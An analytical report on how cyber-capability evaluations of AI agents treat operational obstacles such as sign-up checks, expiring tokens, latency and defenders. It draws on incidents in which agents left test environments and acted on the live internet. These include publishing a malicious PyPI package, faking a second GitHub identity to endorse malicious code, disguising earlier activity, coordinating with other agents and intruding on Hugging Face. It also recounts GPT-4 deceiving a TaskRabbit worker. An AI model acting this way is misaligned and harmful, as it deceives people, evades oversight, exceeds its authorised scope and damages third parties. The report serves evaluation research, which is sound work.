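# How evaluators should count operational obstacles when estimating AI agents' offensive cyber capability

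## What are operational obstacles, and why do they matter to a capability estimate?

Companies that develop large language models test how well each new model can attack computer systems, usually before release, to help decide what safeguards it needs. Several have safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger protection. Most of the testing concerns the technical skill of finding a software flaw and writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to gain access. A real attack also involves a lot of other work. The attacker may need an email account, a phone that can receive a confirmation code, some money, and enough speed to use a login before it expires. An operational obstacle is anything that slows or stops an attack other than the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting a flaw.

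These parts are mostly easy for a person but can be hard for an AI model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its alignment assessment of several test incidents that Claude Mythos 5 chose its method of attack within about 70 actions. The model then spent most of the 1,881-action session trying to publish one software package, largely because it could not register an account.

It isn't obvious whether such a model's rating should reflect its success with the exploit or its trouble with the sign-up form. If the evaluator counts trouble with sign-up forms as a lack of ability, the rating understates what the model can do for a criminal who already has an account. If the evaluator ignores the trouble, the rating may overstate what the model could do on its own, and the developer may restrict a useful product unnecessarily.

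### The terms evaluators use

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools in pursuit of a goal. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe a simple scaffold in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It gives the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action available. The model writes out an action, and the scaffold executes it on a virtual machine, adds the outcome to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. The same model can therefore make a better or worse agent depending on its scaffold. One GPT-4 agent in the study could run commands on a computer, while another could also browse the web and hand subtasks to new copies of itself.

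A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the agent scores by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a version in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network, by any method, to retrieve the flag. Cybench, a widely used collection, has 40 CTF tasks. A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network in which an agent can attempt a multi-step attack. It might represent a fictional firm with staff laptops, a mail server, and a database that only some of the laptops can reach.

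Neither format requires a sign-up form. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report that uses Cybench as "a proxy for discrete technical operations", defines an autonomous cyber attack as one in which the model gets from vulnerability analysis to a functional exploit. An agent can meet that definition without registering for any service.

Two more terms concern how hard the evaluators try. The budget is the cap on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), actions, money or clock time in one run. For example, *TuringSpace* (2026), a study of how models handle CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots), gave the model Kimi K3 at most 50 steps. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. The study's prompts told the models that the user had authorised them to solve the puzzles, which makes evaluators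 less likely to mistake a refusal for an inability.

Kinniment and colleagues went further and rewrote refusals by hand. In one phishing test, where the agent had to obtain a consenting student's login by email, they rewrote ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. They wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. For a similar reason, Anthropic runs its cyber evaluations without the safeguards on its public models.

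Even when evaluators try hard, someone else may get more out of a model than they did. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results "do not upper-bound the risk" from a model. Other people could train it further, write a better scaffold, or build tools that make websites easier for it to use. Building such tools removes operational obstacles, so it's hard to separate eliciting a model's ability from removing the obstacles it faces.

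### Five kinds of obstacle

Verification barriers are checks that a user is human or identifiable, such as a CAPTCHA or a phone or email confirmation. In one of the 48 runs in the Kinniment study, an agent encountered a CAPTCHA while browsing, and the human overseer closed the session. The agent tried other approaches but never completed the task.

Expiring credentials are tokens, sessions or codes that stop working after a set time. One example is the six-digit code a bank sends by text message. A customer enters it within seconds, but an agent that stops to plan may enter it too late.

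Execution latency is the real time an agent takes between seeing a result and completing its next action. Unlike the other obstacles, it belongs to the agent and not to the target. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) found that models set to reason at length could take from 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle that people finish in under a minute. The paper concludes that real-time automated attacks on such puzzles are infeasible, which seems too strong as a lasting claim because it rests on the speed of models available at the start of 2026. The times are also for whole puzzles, which may each take many actions, rather than for single actions. Still, a delay that long would outlast many login sessions.

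Missing resources are things like a phone number, money or an account. Getting one often requires another. The Mythos 5 agent needed an email address to get its account, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. Kinniment and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem three years earlier, when their agents often failed to create accounts with email providers and other web services. The researchers kept some tasks that tested account creation, but for most of the suite they supplied the credentials to test whether the agents could manage the later steps. The phishing agent, for instance, started with an email account and a debit card.

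The remaining kind of obstacle is defenders, human or automated, who detect attacks and respond. For example, PyPI, the public registry for Python software, removed the Mythos 5 package within an hour.

Some of these obstacles are passive, meaning they stay the same whatever the attacker does. Examples include an expiry time, the lack of a phone number, and the agent's own slowness. An agent (or its owner) that finds a solution to a passive obstacle can expect it to keep working for a while. But defenders adapt, so an approach that worked one day may fail the next because they have responded to its success.

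Verification barriers can be passive or active. A fixed picture puzzle is passive, but *CaptchaAgent* (2026), a study of automated CAPTCHA solving, points to active protections outside the puzzle: classifiers that judge visitors by their behaviour, limits on request rates, and checks that escalate as a visitor looks riskier. It also advises site owners to rotate their puzzle generators and retire the puzzle types that current agents can solve. A test that uses one fixed set of puzzles includes none of these defences.

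Adaptation can also lower a barrier. *RADAR* (2026), which assesses how easily AI agents can use government websites, suggests that those sites challenge visitors based on what they do rather than challenging all automation, and possibly keep a list of known agents to let through. The aim is to stop harmful automation without shutting out agents that act for a citizen or a business. If websites do this, a well-behaved agent may meet fewer checks in future than a 2026 test would suggest, which would give an attacker's agent some reason to look well behaved.

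### Three quantities behind one score

A success rate from a cyber test can stand for quite different things. At least three need separating:

1. The best-case capability is the most a model can do under ideal conditions, with strong elicitation, a generous budget and no operational obstacles in the way.
2. The unaided estimate is the chance that the agent succeeds with no human help against the obstacles it would really meet.
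3. The expected harm is the damage to expect once one counts who the attackers are, what they can supply, and what defenders do about it.

Siddik (2026) comes close to this distinction in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the research. He treats benchmarks as a way to give "cyber-capable" a practical meaning, but says that they "do not estimate real-world autonomous cyber risk", partly because each score reflects the fixed conditions of its test. In an experiment he cites by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical, already disclosed flaws when it had the public description of each flaw, and 7% when it didn't. A description is technical information, so lacking one isn't an operational obstacle, but the result shows that one piece of help from the evaluator can account for most of a score.

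Suppose an agent writes a working exploit in 80 out of 100 attempts and completes the registration it needs in 10 out of 100. Its best-case capability on this attack is 80%. If the two kinds of success are independent, its unaided estimate is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. If a criminal who already has an account uses the agent, the chance of success returns to about 80%, provided nothing else is in the way. This is an assisted estimate, meaning the chance that the agent succeeds when a specified attacker removes specified obstacles for it. None of these figures gives the expected harm, which also depends on how many such criminals there are, how often they try, and how much damage each success does before somebody stops it.

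The same obstacle can be irrelevant to one of these quantities and decisive for another. If a website requires a phone number, the requirement doesn't affect best-case capability, because the evaluators would supply one, but it may decide the unaided estimate by itself. Its effect on expected harm depends on who is attacking. A criminal using the agent as a tool can probably supply a number cheaply, in which case the agent's failure to get one is a spurious failure, weak evidence that the attack is beyond it. An agent running without an operator would have to get the number itself.

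Kinniment and colleagues had that second case in mind. They define "autonomous replication and adaptation" to include making money and using it to obtain more computing power. An evaluator testing that ability can't dismiss a lack of money as an inconvenience, because getting money is part of the test.

Many tests of best-case capability include no defenders, though an attacker generally can't pay to remove them the way he might buy a phone number. Defenders reduce expected harm both by lowering the chance that an attack succeeds and by cutting short the damage when one does.

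Latency can affect a score meant to exclude operational obstacles. If evaluators cap clock time, a slow agent may run out of time on a problem it would otherwise have solved, so the "best-case" score partly measures speed. Capping the number of actions avoids this, but it penalises agents that take many small steps.

### The GPT-4 CAPTCHA test of 2023

The best-known early case is a test of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, to test whether it could acquire resources and copy itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker provided the results. ARC Evals' longer account,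 *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much the evaluators helped. They told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, an email account, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. They had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher clicked and typed for the model, and was "fairly forgiving" when its commands were ambiguous. When a CAPTCHA blocked the login to the new account, the model proposed delegating it to another instance of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model came up with the vision-impairment excuse by itself. Even with this help, it never logged in, because the CAPTCHA timed out before it had reviewed and tipped the worker and returned to the page.

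ARC Evals explain that they helped the model past difficulties that seemed fairly trivial so they could explore abilities just beyond its reach. This is reasonable, but it means the run supports something like an assisted estimate, based on a single attempt with a single worker. ARC's preliminary finding was that the model, unaided, was ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources. Some retellings don't distinguish between assisted and unaided ability. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) acknowledges "heavy human scaffolding" but concludes that GPT-4 was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a run in which the evaluators chose the plan and paid for it. In a study by Kinniment and colleagues later in 2023, the same team stopped giving hints to agents that got stuck but still supplied accounts for most of the tasks.

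## What happened when agents met these obstacles on the live internet?

The best evidence on how agents cope with real sign-up forms and defenders comes from cyber tests that went wrong in 2026. The logs show where much of the agents' effort went, although the tests weren't designed to measure operational obstacles. The Mythos 5 run has the most detailed record.

### The Mythos 5 run

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task set in a fictional company. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the environment, the model did have internet access. Anthropic leaves the cyber classifiers used on its public products off in such tests. It later checked the transcript against them and found that they would have triggered within the first 7,000 tokens.

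By action 30 the model had reached the real internet. It then found signs that the fictional company would install software from PyPI, and decided to publish a malicious package there for the company to install. Anthropic considers it plausible that the designers intended this solution, but isn't sure. The model needed a PyPI account to publish the package.

The table below follows the timeline in Anthropic's September assessment. Most markers on that timeline are round numbers, so the table's counts and shares are approximate. The table omits a gap of six actions after publication.

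| Actions | What the model was doing | Number of actions | Share of 1,881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | Starting the task; reaching the real internet at action 30 | 60 | 3% |
| 60–69 | Deciding to publish a malicious package | 9 | under 1% |
| 69–85 | No label | 16 | 1% |
| 85–300 | Trying email providers | 215 | 11% |
| 300–560 | Looking for a phone number and, briefly, for money | 260 | 14% |
| 560–1395 | No label | 835 | 44% |
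| 1395–1450 | Publishing the package, which real machines install | 55 | 3% |
| 1456–1560 | Collecting credentials and using them on a real company | 104 | 6% |
| 1560–1685 | No label | 125 | 7% |
| 1685–1881 | Trying a second malicious package | 196 | 10% |

The agent took about 1,326 actions, or 70% of the session, between choosing a plan and starting to publish. Only 475 actions, or 25% of the session, fall in stages that Anthropic labels as a search for email, a phone number or money. The main uncertainty is the unlabelled stretch of 835 actions.

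Anthropic says the model spent "most of the session" trying to upload the package. Most of the 1,881 actions means at least 941. The labelled searches and the publication itself account for 530 of those, so at least 411 more, about half of the unlabelled actions, should belong to the same effort. That number could be lower if Anthropic was also counting the second package. Operational obstacles therefore probably took up between half and 70% of the session.

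The model eventually returned to email, found a free provider that PyPI accepted, and registered. According to press accounts of the transcript, tokens issued during registration kept expiring before the model finished, and it succeeded once it acted faster. If so, part of the long delay reflects the model's slowness rather than its skill at the checks.

How the model handled obstacles also depended on whether it thought it was on the real internet. At action 81 it noticed the bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it decided that the internet was probably simulated. At action 396 it considered whether a cryptocurrency payment service would have a button for simulating a payment, since simulations often do. At another point it entered a standard test card number on a real checkout page.

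An agent that knew it was on the real internet would have less reason to try such things, so the 260 actions spent on the phone number and money may overstate how hard those obstacles are. But that knowledge might also have ended the attempt. When Anthropic replayed the run and told the model explicitly that the host was on the public internet, the model always gave up the original route to PyPI, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

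Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes that all belonged to security vendors, which scan new packages by installing them in isolation. The only real company the model broke into was one of these vendors, whose scanner leaked its own credentials. The model used them to get into the vendor's live database.

Sources differ on how long the package was available. Anthropic's July account gives roughly one hour. The September assessment first gave about 90 minutes, but Anthropic corrected this to less than an hour on 10 September. Some summaries, such as noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, still have the 90-minute figure.

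The session timed out while the model was preparing another package, apparently without having reached the flag. A capture-the-flag test would give it the same failing score as an agent that never got past the registration form.

### How the size of the obstacle depends on the unit

The 70% figure is a share of actions. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reports that the published transcript is 1,022 pages long. Press estimates of how much of it concerns the sign-up struggle range from about 150 pages (15%) to one reader's estimate of 95%, with "hundreds of pages" in between.

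These estimates may measure different things. A count of the pages about the CAPTCHA would leave out the search for a phone number. The 95% figure fits the timeline only if nearly everything after action 85, including the use of the stolen credentials, counts as part of the obstacle. Page counts are also a poor measure of effort, because one action that prints a long web page can fill as much space as many short commands.

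Tokens would be a better measure of computing effort. Anthropic's timeline doesn't give token counts, but we can roughly estimate their distribution from when the scaffold compacted the session, which it does when the model's working memory fills up, by replacing earlier material with a summary. This happened at about actions 870 and 1690, so the first two stretches were about equally long (870 and 820 actions). If the scaffold compacts at a fixed length, the average number of tokens per action didn't change much between them, and the share of tokens spent between plan and publication was probably also around 70%.

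The time taken is harder to estimate. Anthropic says that each run in its four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A run of 1,881 actions would therefore have averaged 19 to 65 seconds per action. At a steady pace, the agent would have taken 7 to 24 hours to get from plan to publication.

The pace was probably not steady, judging by another run in the same assessment. In that run, an internal research model was working on a target machine that the environment shut down after 24 hours, and the model found it shut down at action 486 of about 1,329. If the machine started when the run did, the first 37% of the actions took about 24 hours of a run that lasted at most 34, so converting actions into hours at a fixed rate would have given badly wrong times.

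A more basic problem with shares is that they depend on how long the session continues after the obstacle, even though the obstacle stays the same size. If the Mythos 5 session had timed out at action 1,450, the same 1,326 actions would have been 91% of it. If it had run twice as long as it did, they would have been 35%.

The absolute numbers are more useful for estimating capability. The agent needed about 1,300 actions, and probably between several hours and a day, to get from a plan to a published package, which its budget allowed. An evaluator who had capped the run at 1,000 actions would have recorded that the agent could not register an account.

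### An attack that needed no account

The share of a run spent on operational obstacles also depends on the route the agent takes. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. Ordinary technical difficulty took up 1,807 of its 2,074 actions (87%), which it spent attacking the intended target without success.

Then the model searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name. It found the company's web application at about action 1816, and about 25 actions later, by action 1841, it was downloading users' email addresses. The application was open to the internet and poorly protected, so the model didn't have to buy a phone number or wait for anyone to install anything. Anthropic says the models in its incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex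 vulnerabilities.

So the 1,300 actions in the Mythos 5 run reflect the difficulty of publishing on PyPI, and perhaps on similar sites, rather than a difficulty common to all attacks by AI agents. An evaluator who applied the figure to every attack would underestimate agents' ability to carry out attacks that need no account.

### UK AISI's runs of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in July 2026. In this case, the evaluators had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

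In 10 of the 122 runs, investigators found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents went beyond the test in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These rates measure how often agents went beyond the test, not how often those that did would get past a given obstacle. UK AISI also found that misconfigured prompts in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its scope, which probably raised the rates.

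In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and it obtained the accounts it needed. Willison (2026), quoting UK AISI's technical paper, describes one account that submitted the code and a second that posed as another user endorsing it. Registration had held up the same model for most of its PyPI run but didn't stop it on GitHub. The two sites may have different checks, which is a reason not to treat account registration as a single ability that a model has or lacks.

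People stopped the agent. A maintainer of the project refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious, opened it in an isolated environment, and warned others. (Willison reports that the agent briefly gained access to that environment.) The agent responded by editing its earlier activity to look harmless. The run's timeline covers 34.5 hours, so the agent had time to adapt, but none of its attempts worked. Still, UK AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" because the outcome depended on human vigilance.

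A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) summarises the technical paper as saying that none of these runs captured the flag, and lists human vigilance, the platforms' defences and exhausted token budgets as the reasons. This account is second-hand, but it usefully includes different kinds of obstacle. The evaluators chose the token budget and another user could raise it, but an attacker can't remove a maintainer's vigilance by spending more on tokens.

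An agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had made. Later agents found the messages and used them. An obstacle such as a sign-up form may therefore take the first agent many actions to get past and later agents almost none. If an account took 1,300 actions to obtain and ten agents used it, the average would be 130 actions per agent.

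It also means the 43 Mythos 5 runs were not independent trials. The same problem may have occurred in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the model found user accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Evaluators who run many agents against the live internet can't assume that each one encounters an environment unaffected by the others.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

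The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was larger. In July 2026 several OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and reached the company's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction, which gives about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters over four and a half days. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds.

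Hugging Face said that most of these actions "failed" and "went nowhere", although together they gradually opened a way in (Fortune, 2026). According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered action was on 9 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

An attack can therefore succeed even when most of its actions fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 6,280 clusters independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a way forward. The agents could expect about six advances, and their chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.999^6280, or 99.8%. An evaluator who watched only a hundred of those clusters would most likely see no advances.

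This is good evidence of persistence, but weaker evidence about operational obstacles than the headline number suggests. The published totals don't separate failed exploits from expired logins or missing accounts. Some of the actions that changed nothing weren't meant to. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. The total also pools the work of more than one agent, and it counts the actions that investigators could recover from logs. Comparing it with the 1,881 actions of the Mythos 5 run therefore doesn't show that one attack was nine times as hard as the other.

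Persistence can also expose an agent when someone is watching. Hugging Face used language models to sort through its security alerts and credits the correlation of several signals with revealing the intrusion. Each failed attempt may add another signal. The Mythos 5 agent could try email providers for hundreds of actions with no apparent response from anyone, but an agent inside a monitored network may not have that long.

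### What one unplanned run can and cannot show

The Mythos 5 run shows that an agent can get from a plan to a published package on the real PyPI registry without human help, despite registration checks meant to keep bots out. For that model, an evaluator can no longer cite those checks as a reason to set the estimate of its unaided success at this step to zero.

One success in one attempt is very little evidence of how far above zero the estimate should be. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with any true success rate above 2.5%. Even that lower bound is too generous, because the calculation assumes that someone picked the run without knowing how it ended. Anthropic found its incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and then about 481 million, for cases in which a model reached the internet and did harm. The wider search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.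 A run in which the agent gave up at the registration page would have done less harm, so it could easily be missing from the published list.

The source of the runs matters too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that cyber evaluations reward persistence and "working around obstacles", and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With so many runs, somebody will eventually see a very persistent one. Siddik, who reviewed the records of the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's first three incidents, declines to estimate from them how often such incidents happen. That seems right, and the same caution applies to estimating how often agents get past a sign-up form.

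Anthropic and UK AISI have both repeated the run in simulation. In Anthropic's version of the capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated scenarios to test whether eight models would attack software projects unrelated to their task.

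These experiments have larger samples than the original incidents, but they measure only what a model is willing to try. A simulator makes up the websites' responses to the agent's actions, so it determines how hard a registration check is and how suspicious a maintainer is. Järviniemi and colleagues also resumed the GitHub attack from just before the agent submitted its code and gave the agent 50 more turns. That was enough to see whether it would keep attacking, and Mythos 5 did in every sample, even after the researchers had made 16 edits to its notes to indicate that the target was a real person outside the test. But 50 turns are far too few to reproduce an obstacle like PyPI's registration, which took the same model more than a thousand actions to get past.

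## Which obstacles do current cyber tests include, and which do they leave out?

The PyPI registration page became part of a cyber test by accident, and evaluators include few obstacles like it in the tests they design. The number depends mostly on how closely the test resembles a real network. Tests range from small puzzles on one machine to live networks with real users and security staff.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

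A typical capture-the-flag task contains almost none of the five kinds of obstacle. The agent starts with a working connection to a machine it knows is vulnerable. It needs no account with an outside service, and nobody is watching it. If the budget is in tokens or actions, there is also no limit on how long each step can take.

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes other obstacles these tasks tend to lack. The target is usually a handful of Linux machines that can all reach one another, so the agent has little to explore and few false leads to follow. Finding the flag doesn't show that the agent could have got stolen data out of the network. Tasks with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find, although an agent's ability to avoid detection is "probably the first thing" Ghanem would want to check.

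He also suggests that the tasks are like this because people design them for human players, who don't want to spend a weekend on the "incredibly boring" parts of a real attack. But he thinks evaluators could probably learn the most about what holds models back from those parts. Registering an email account is a good example.

The format is useful because a program can grade the result by checking for the flag, and public competitions supply human results for comparison. But the strongest models now solve many of the hardest tasks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete a year earlier. These scores are fairly close to best-case capability on separate skills but contain little information about operational obstacles.

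### Cyber ranges without defenders

UK AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether an agent could combine separate skills. The range is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which UK AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

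A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The improvement is uncertain because each version had only ten attempts, and two equally good versions would differ by at least this much by chance more than a third of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version never completed it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

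The Last Ones tests what an agent can do once somebody has given it access to the network. Ghanem explained in 2025 that UK AISI's ranges assumed initial access because attackers have many ways to get it, and the institute wanted to know what an agent could do next. That choice is sensible, but it leaves out the stage at which an outside attacker is most likely to need an email account, a phone number or a convincing false identity. The 3 in 10 figure is therefore an assisted estimate, which assumes that the attacker supplies the initial access.

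UK AISI also notes that the range had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the agent wasn't penalized for actions that would trigger a security alert. Without that penalty, an agent may choose a noisy method even when it knows a quieter one, so evaluators can't work out how it would have done against defenders by counting the actions in its transcripts that would have triggered alerts. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access, but isn't sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

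Performance was still improving at the budget of 100 million tokens, so UK AISI expects that a larger budget would have produced better results. The token budget did not limit clock time.

### Ranges and tasks with defences

UK AISI said in its Mythos Preview evaluation that ranges without defences would soon be too easy for evaluators to tell the best models apart. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software on each machine that looks for signs of an attack) and real-time incident response. Other researchers had already added simpler defences to their tests.

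*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) puts some targets behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests to a website if they look like attacks. In 17 of its 32 challenges, the agent attacks a single known flaw on one machine. Another seven involve several machines, and most of these challenges include some harmless machines. Five require the agent to break into one machine to reach the next, and the last three have firewalls. Seven models had up to five attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got a weighted score of 0.241 out of 1. All seven models scored zero on the firewall challenges, in as many as 105 attempts altogether.

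Liu and colleagues conclude that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". They tested models from 2025, and not always the strongest ones (GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5), so their conclusion has little bearing on the models of late 2026. It's also debatable whether the firewalls in their tests are operational obstacles. These were up-to-date products with no publicly known weaknesses, so the agent had to discover a new one, which is the same sort of technical problem as finding a flaw in the target. In a test like this, repeated suspicious requests also don't lead the firewall to alert anyone.

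The challenges with harmless machines are more informative about the tedious parts of an attack. Several models could exploit a flaw when the vulnerable machine was the only one present, but none could when the same machine was one of several and the agent had to work out which to attack. The step limit may have contributed to these failures. Agents had 80 steps for the single-machine challenges and 150 for everything else. In its PyPI run, Mythos 5 was still trying email providers at action 150.

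Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave the attacker a live opponent. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a platform for security training. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to break into the opposing team's, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. (Alias Robotics, the first author's employer, makes the agent software that the study tested.)

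The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases (54.3%), significantly more often than the attacking agents gained initial access (13 of 46, or 28.3%). The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% if success also required keeping their services running, and to 15.2% if it required keeping the attacker out as well. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

Balassone and colleagues present the result as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. But their operational constraints apply only to the defenders. The attackers' 28.3% initial access rate is the same in every comparison, so the study doesn't measure how operational constraints affect an attack. Initial access is also a lenient measure of attackers' success. Only one of the 46 teams (2%) went on to take full control of the opposing machine, and comparing that rate with the defenders' success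 rate under the strictest definition would have favoured the defenders again.

The matches also don't measure how much a defender reduces an attacker's chances, because every match had a defender. In a rough comparison, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 where it patched nothing (24%). This doesn't mean that patching helps attackers, because the numbers are small, some patches may have come too late, and a flaw that is easy for one agent to patch may be easy for another to exploit. But the results give no sign that the defenders made much difference. A better experiment would run the same attacking agent against each machine with and without a defender.

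#### Zero Energy

UK AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, in December 2026. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of the range's protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated endpoint protection. The designers planted no route for the attacker to find. An agent started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

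Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but it is a big increase from 3 in 10 on an easier range eight months earlier.

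UK AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This seems right for best-case capability, since a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. But it would be a mistake to treat the success rate as a floor for attacks on real companies, because the range left out several obstacles that a real company would have.

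Of the three kinds of defence UK AISI had planned in April, Zero Energy had only the endpoint software. Most importantly, it had no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's alerts) and nobody, human or AI, to respond to an incident. The endpoint software stopped none of the 23 completed runs, although UK AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work properly in the simulation. A fault in the network's router also let the agents reach internal services from the start, without first breaking into outward-facing machines. UK AISI plans to correct this and test agents starting both outside and inside the network.

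Because there were no defenders, the agents could also be slow. Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra presumably comes from one fast run. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the company cut off the agents about two days after they entered its production systems. The test networks are very different from Hugging Face's, but a defender that took two days to respond would have been too late to stop a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run and might have caught many of the GPT-6 Astra runs. A team that responded within an hour or two could have interrupted nearly all the runs, provided it noticed the agents.

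The published results from Zero Energy don't show whether a security team would have noticed the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, says the results don't provide evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". The centre also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A company with weak controls and no security team might therefore be easier to attack than Zero Energy, but a good security team would make a company with Zero Energy's controls harder to attack.

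Technical difficulty can still stop an attack even when there are no operational obstacles. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level.

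### Live networks

A test on a live network includes obstacles that no designer thought of. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared how well ten professionals and several AI agents found vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel. The better of its two configurations found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. About 82% of its submissions were valid.

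According to the study's summary, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version scored 53 points and beat half of the professionals. The stronger version, which scored 95 and came second, cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional.

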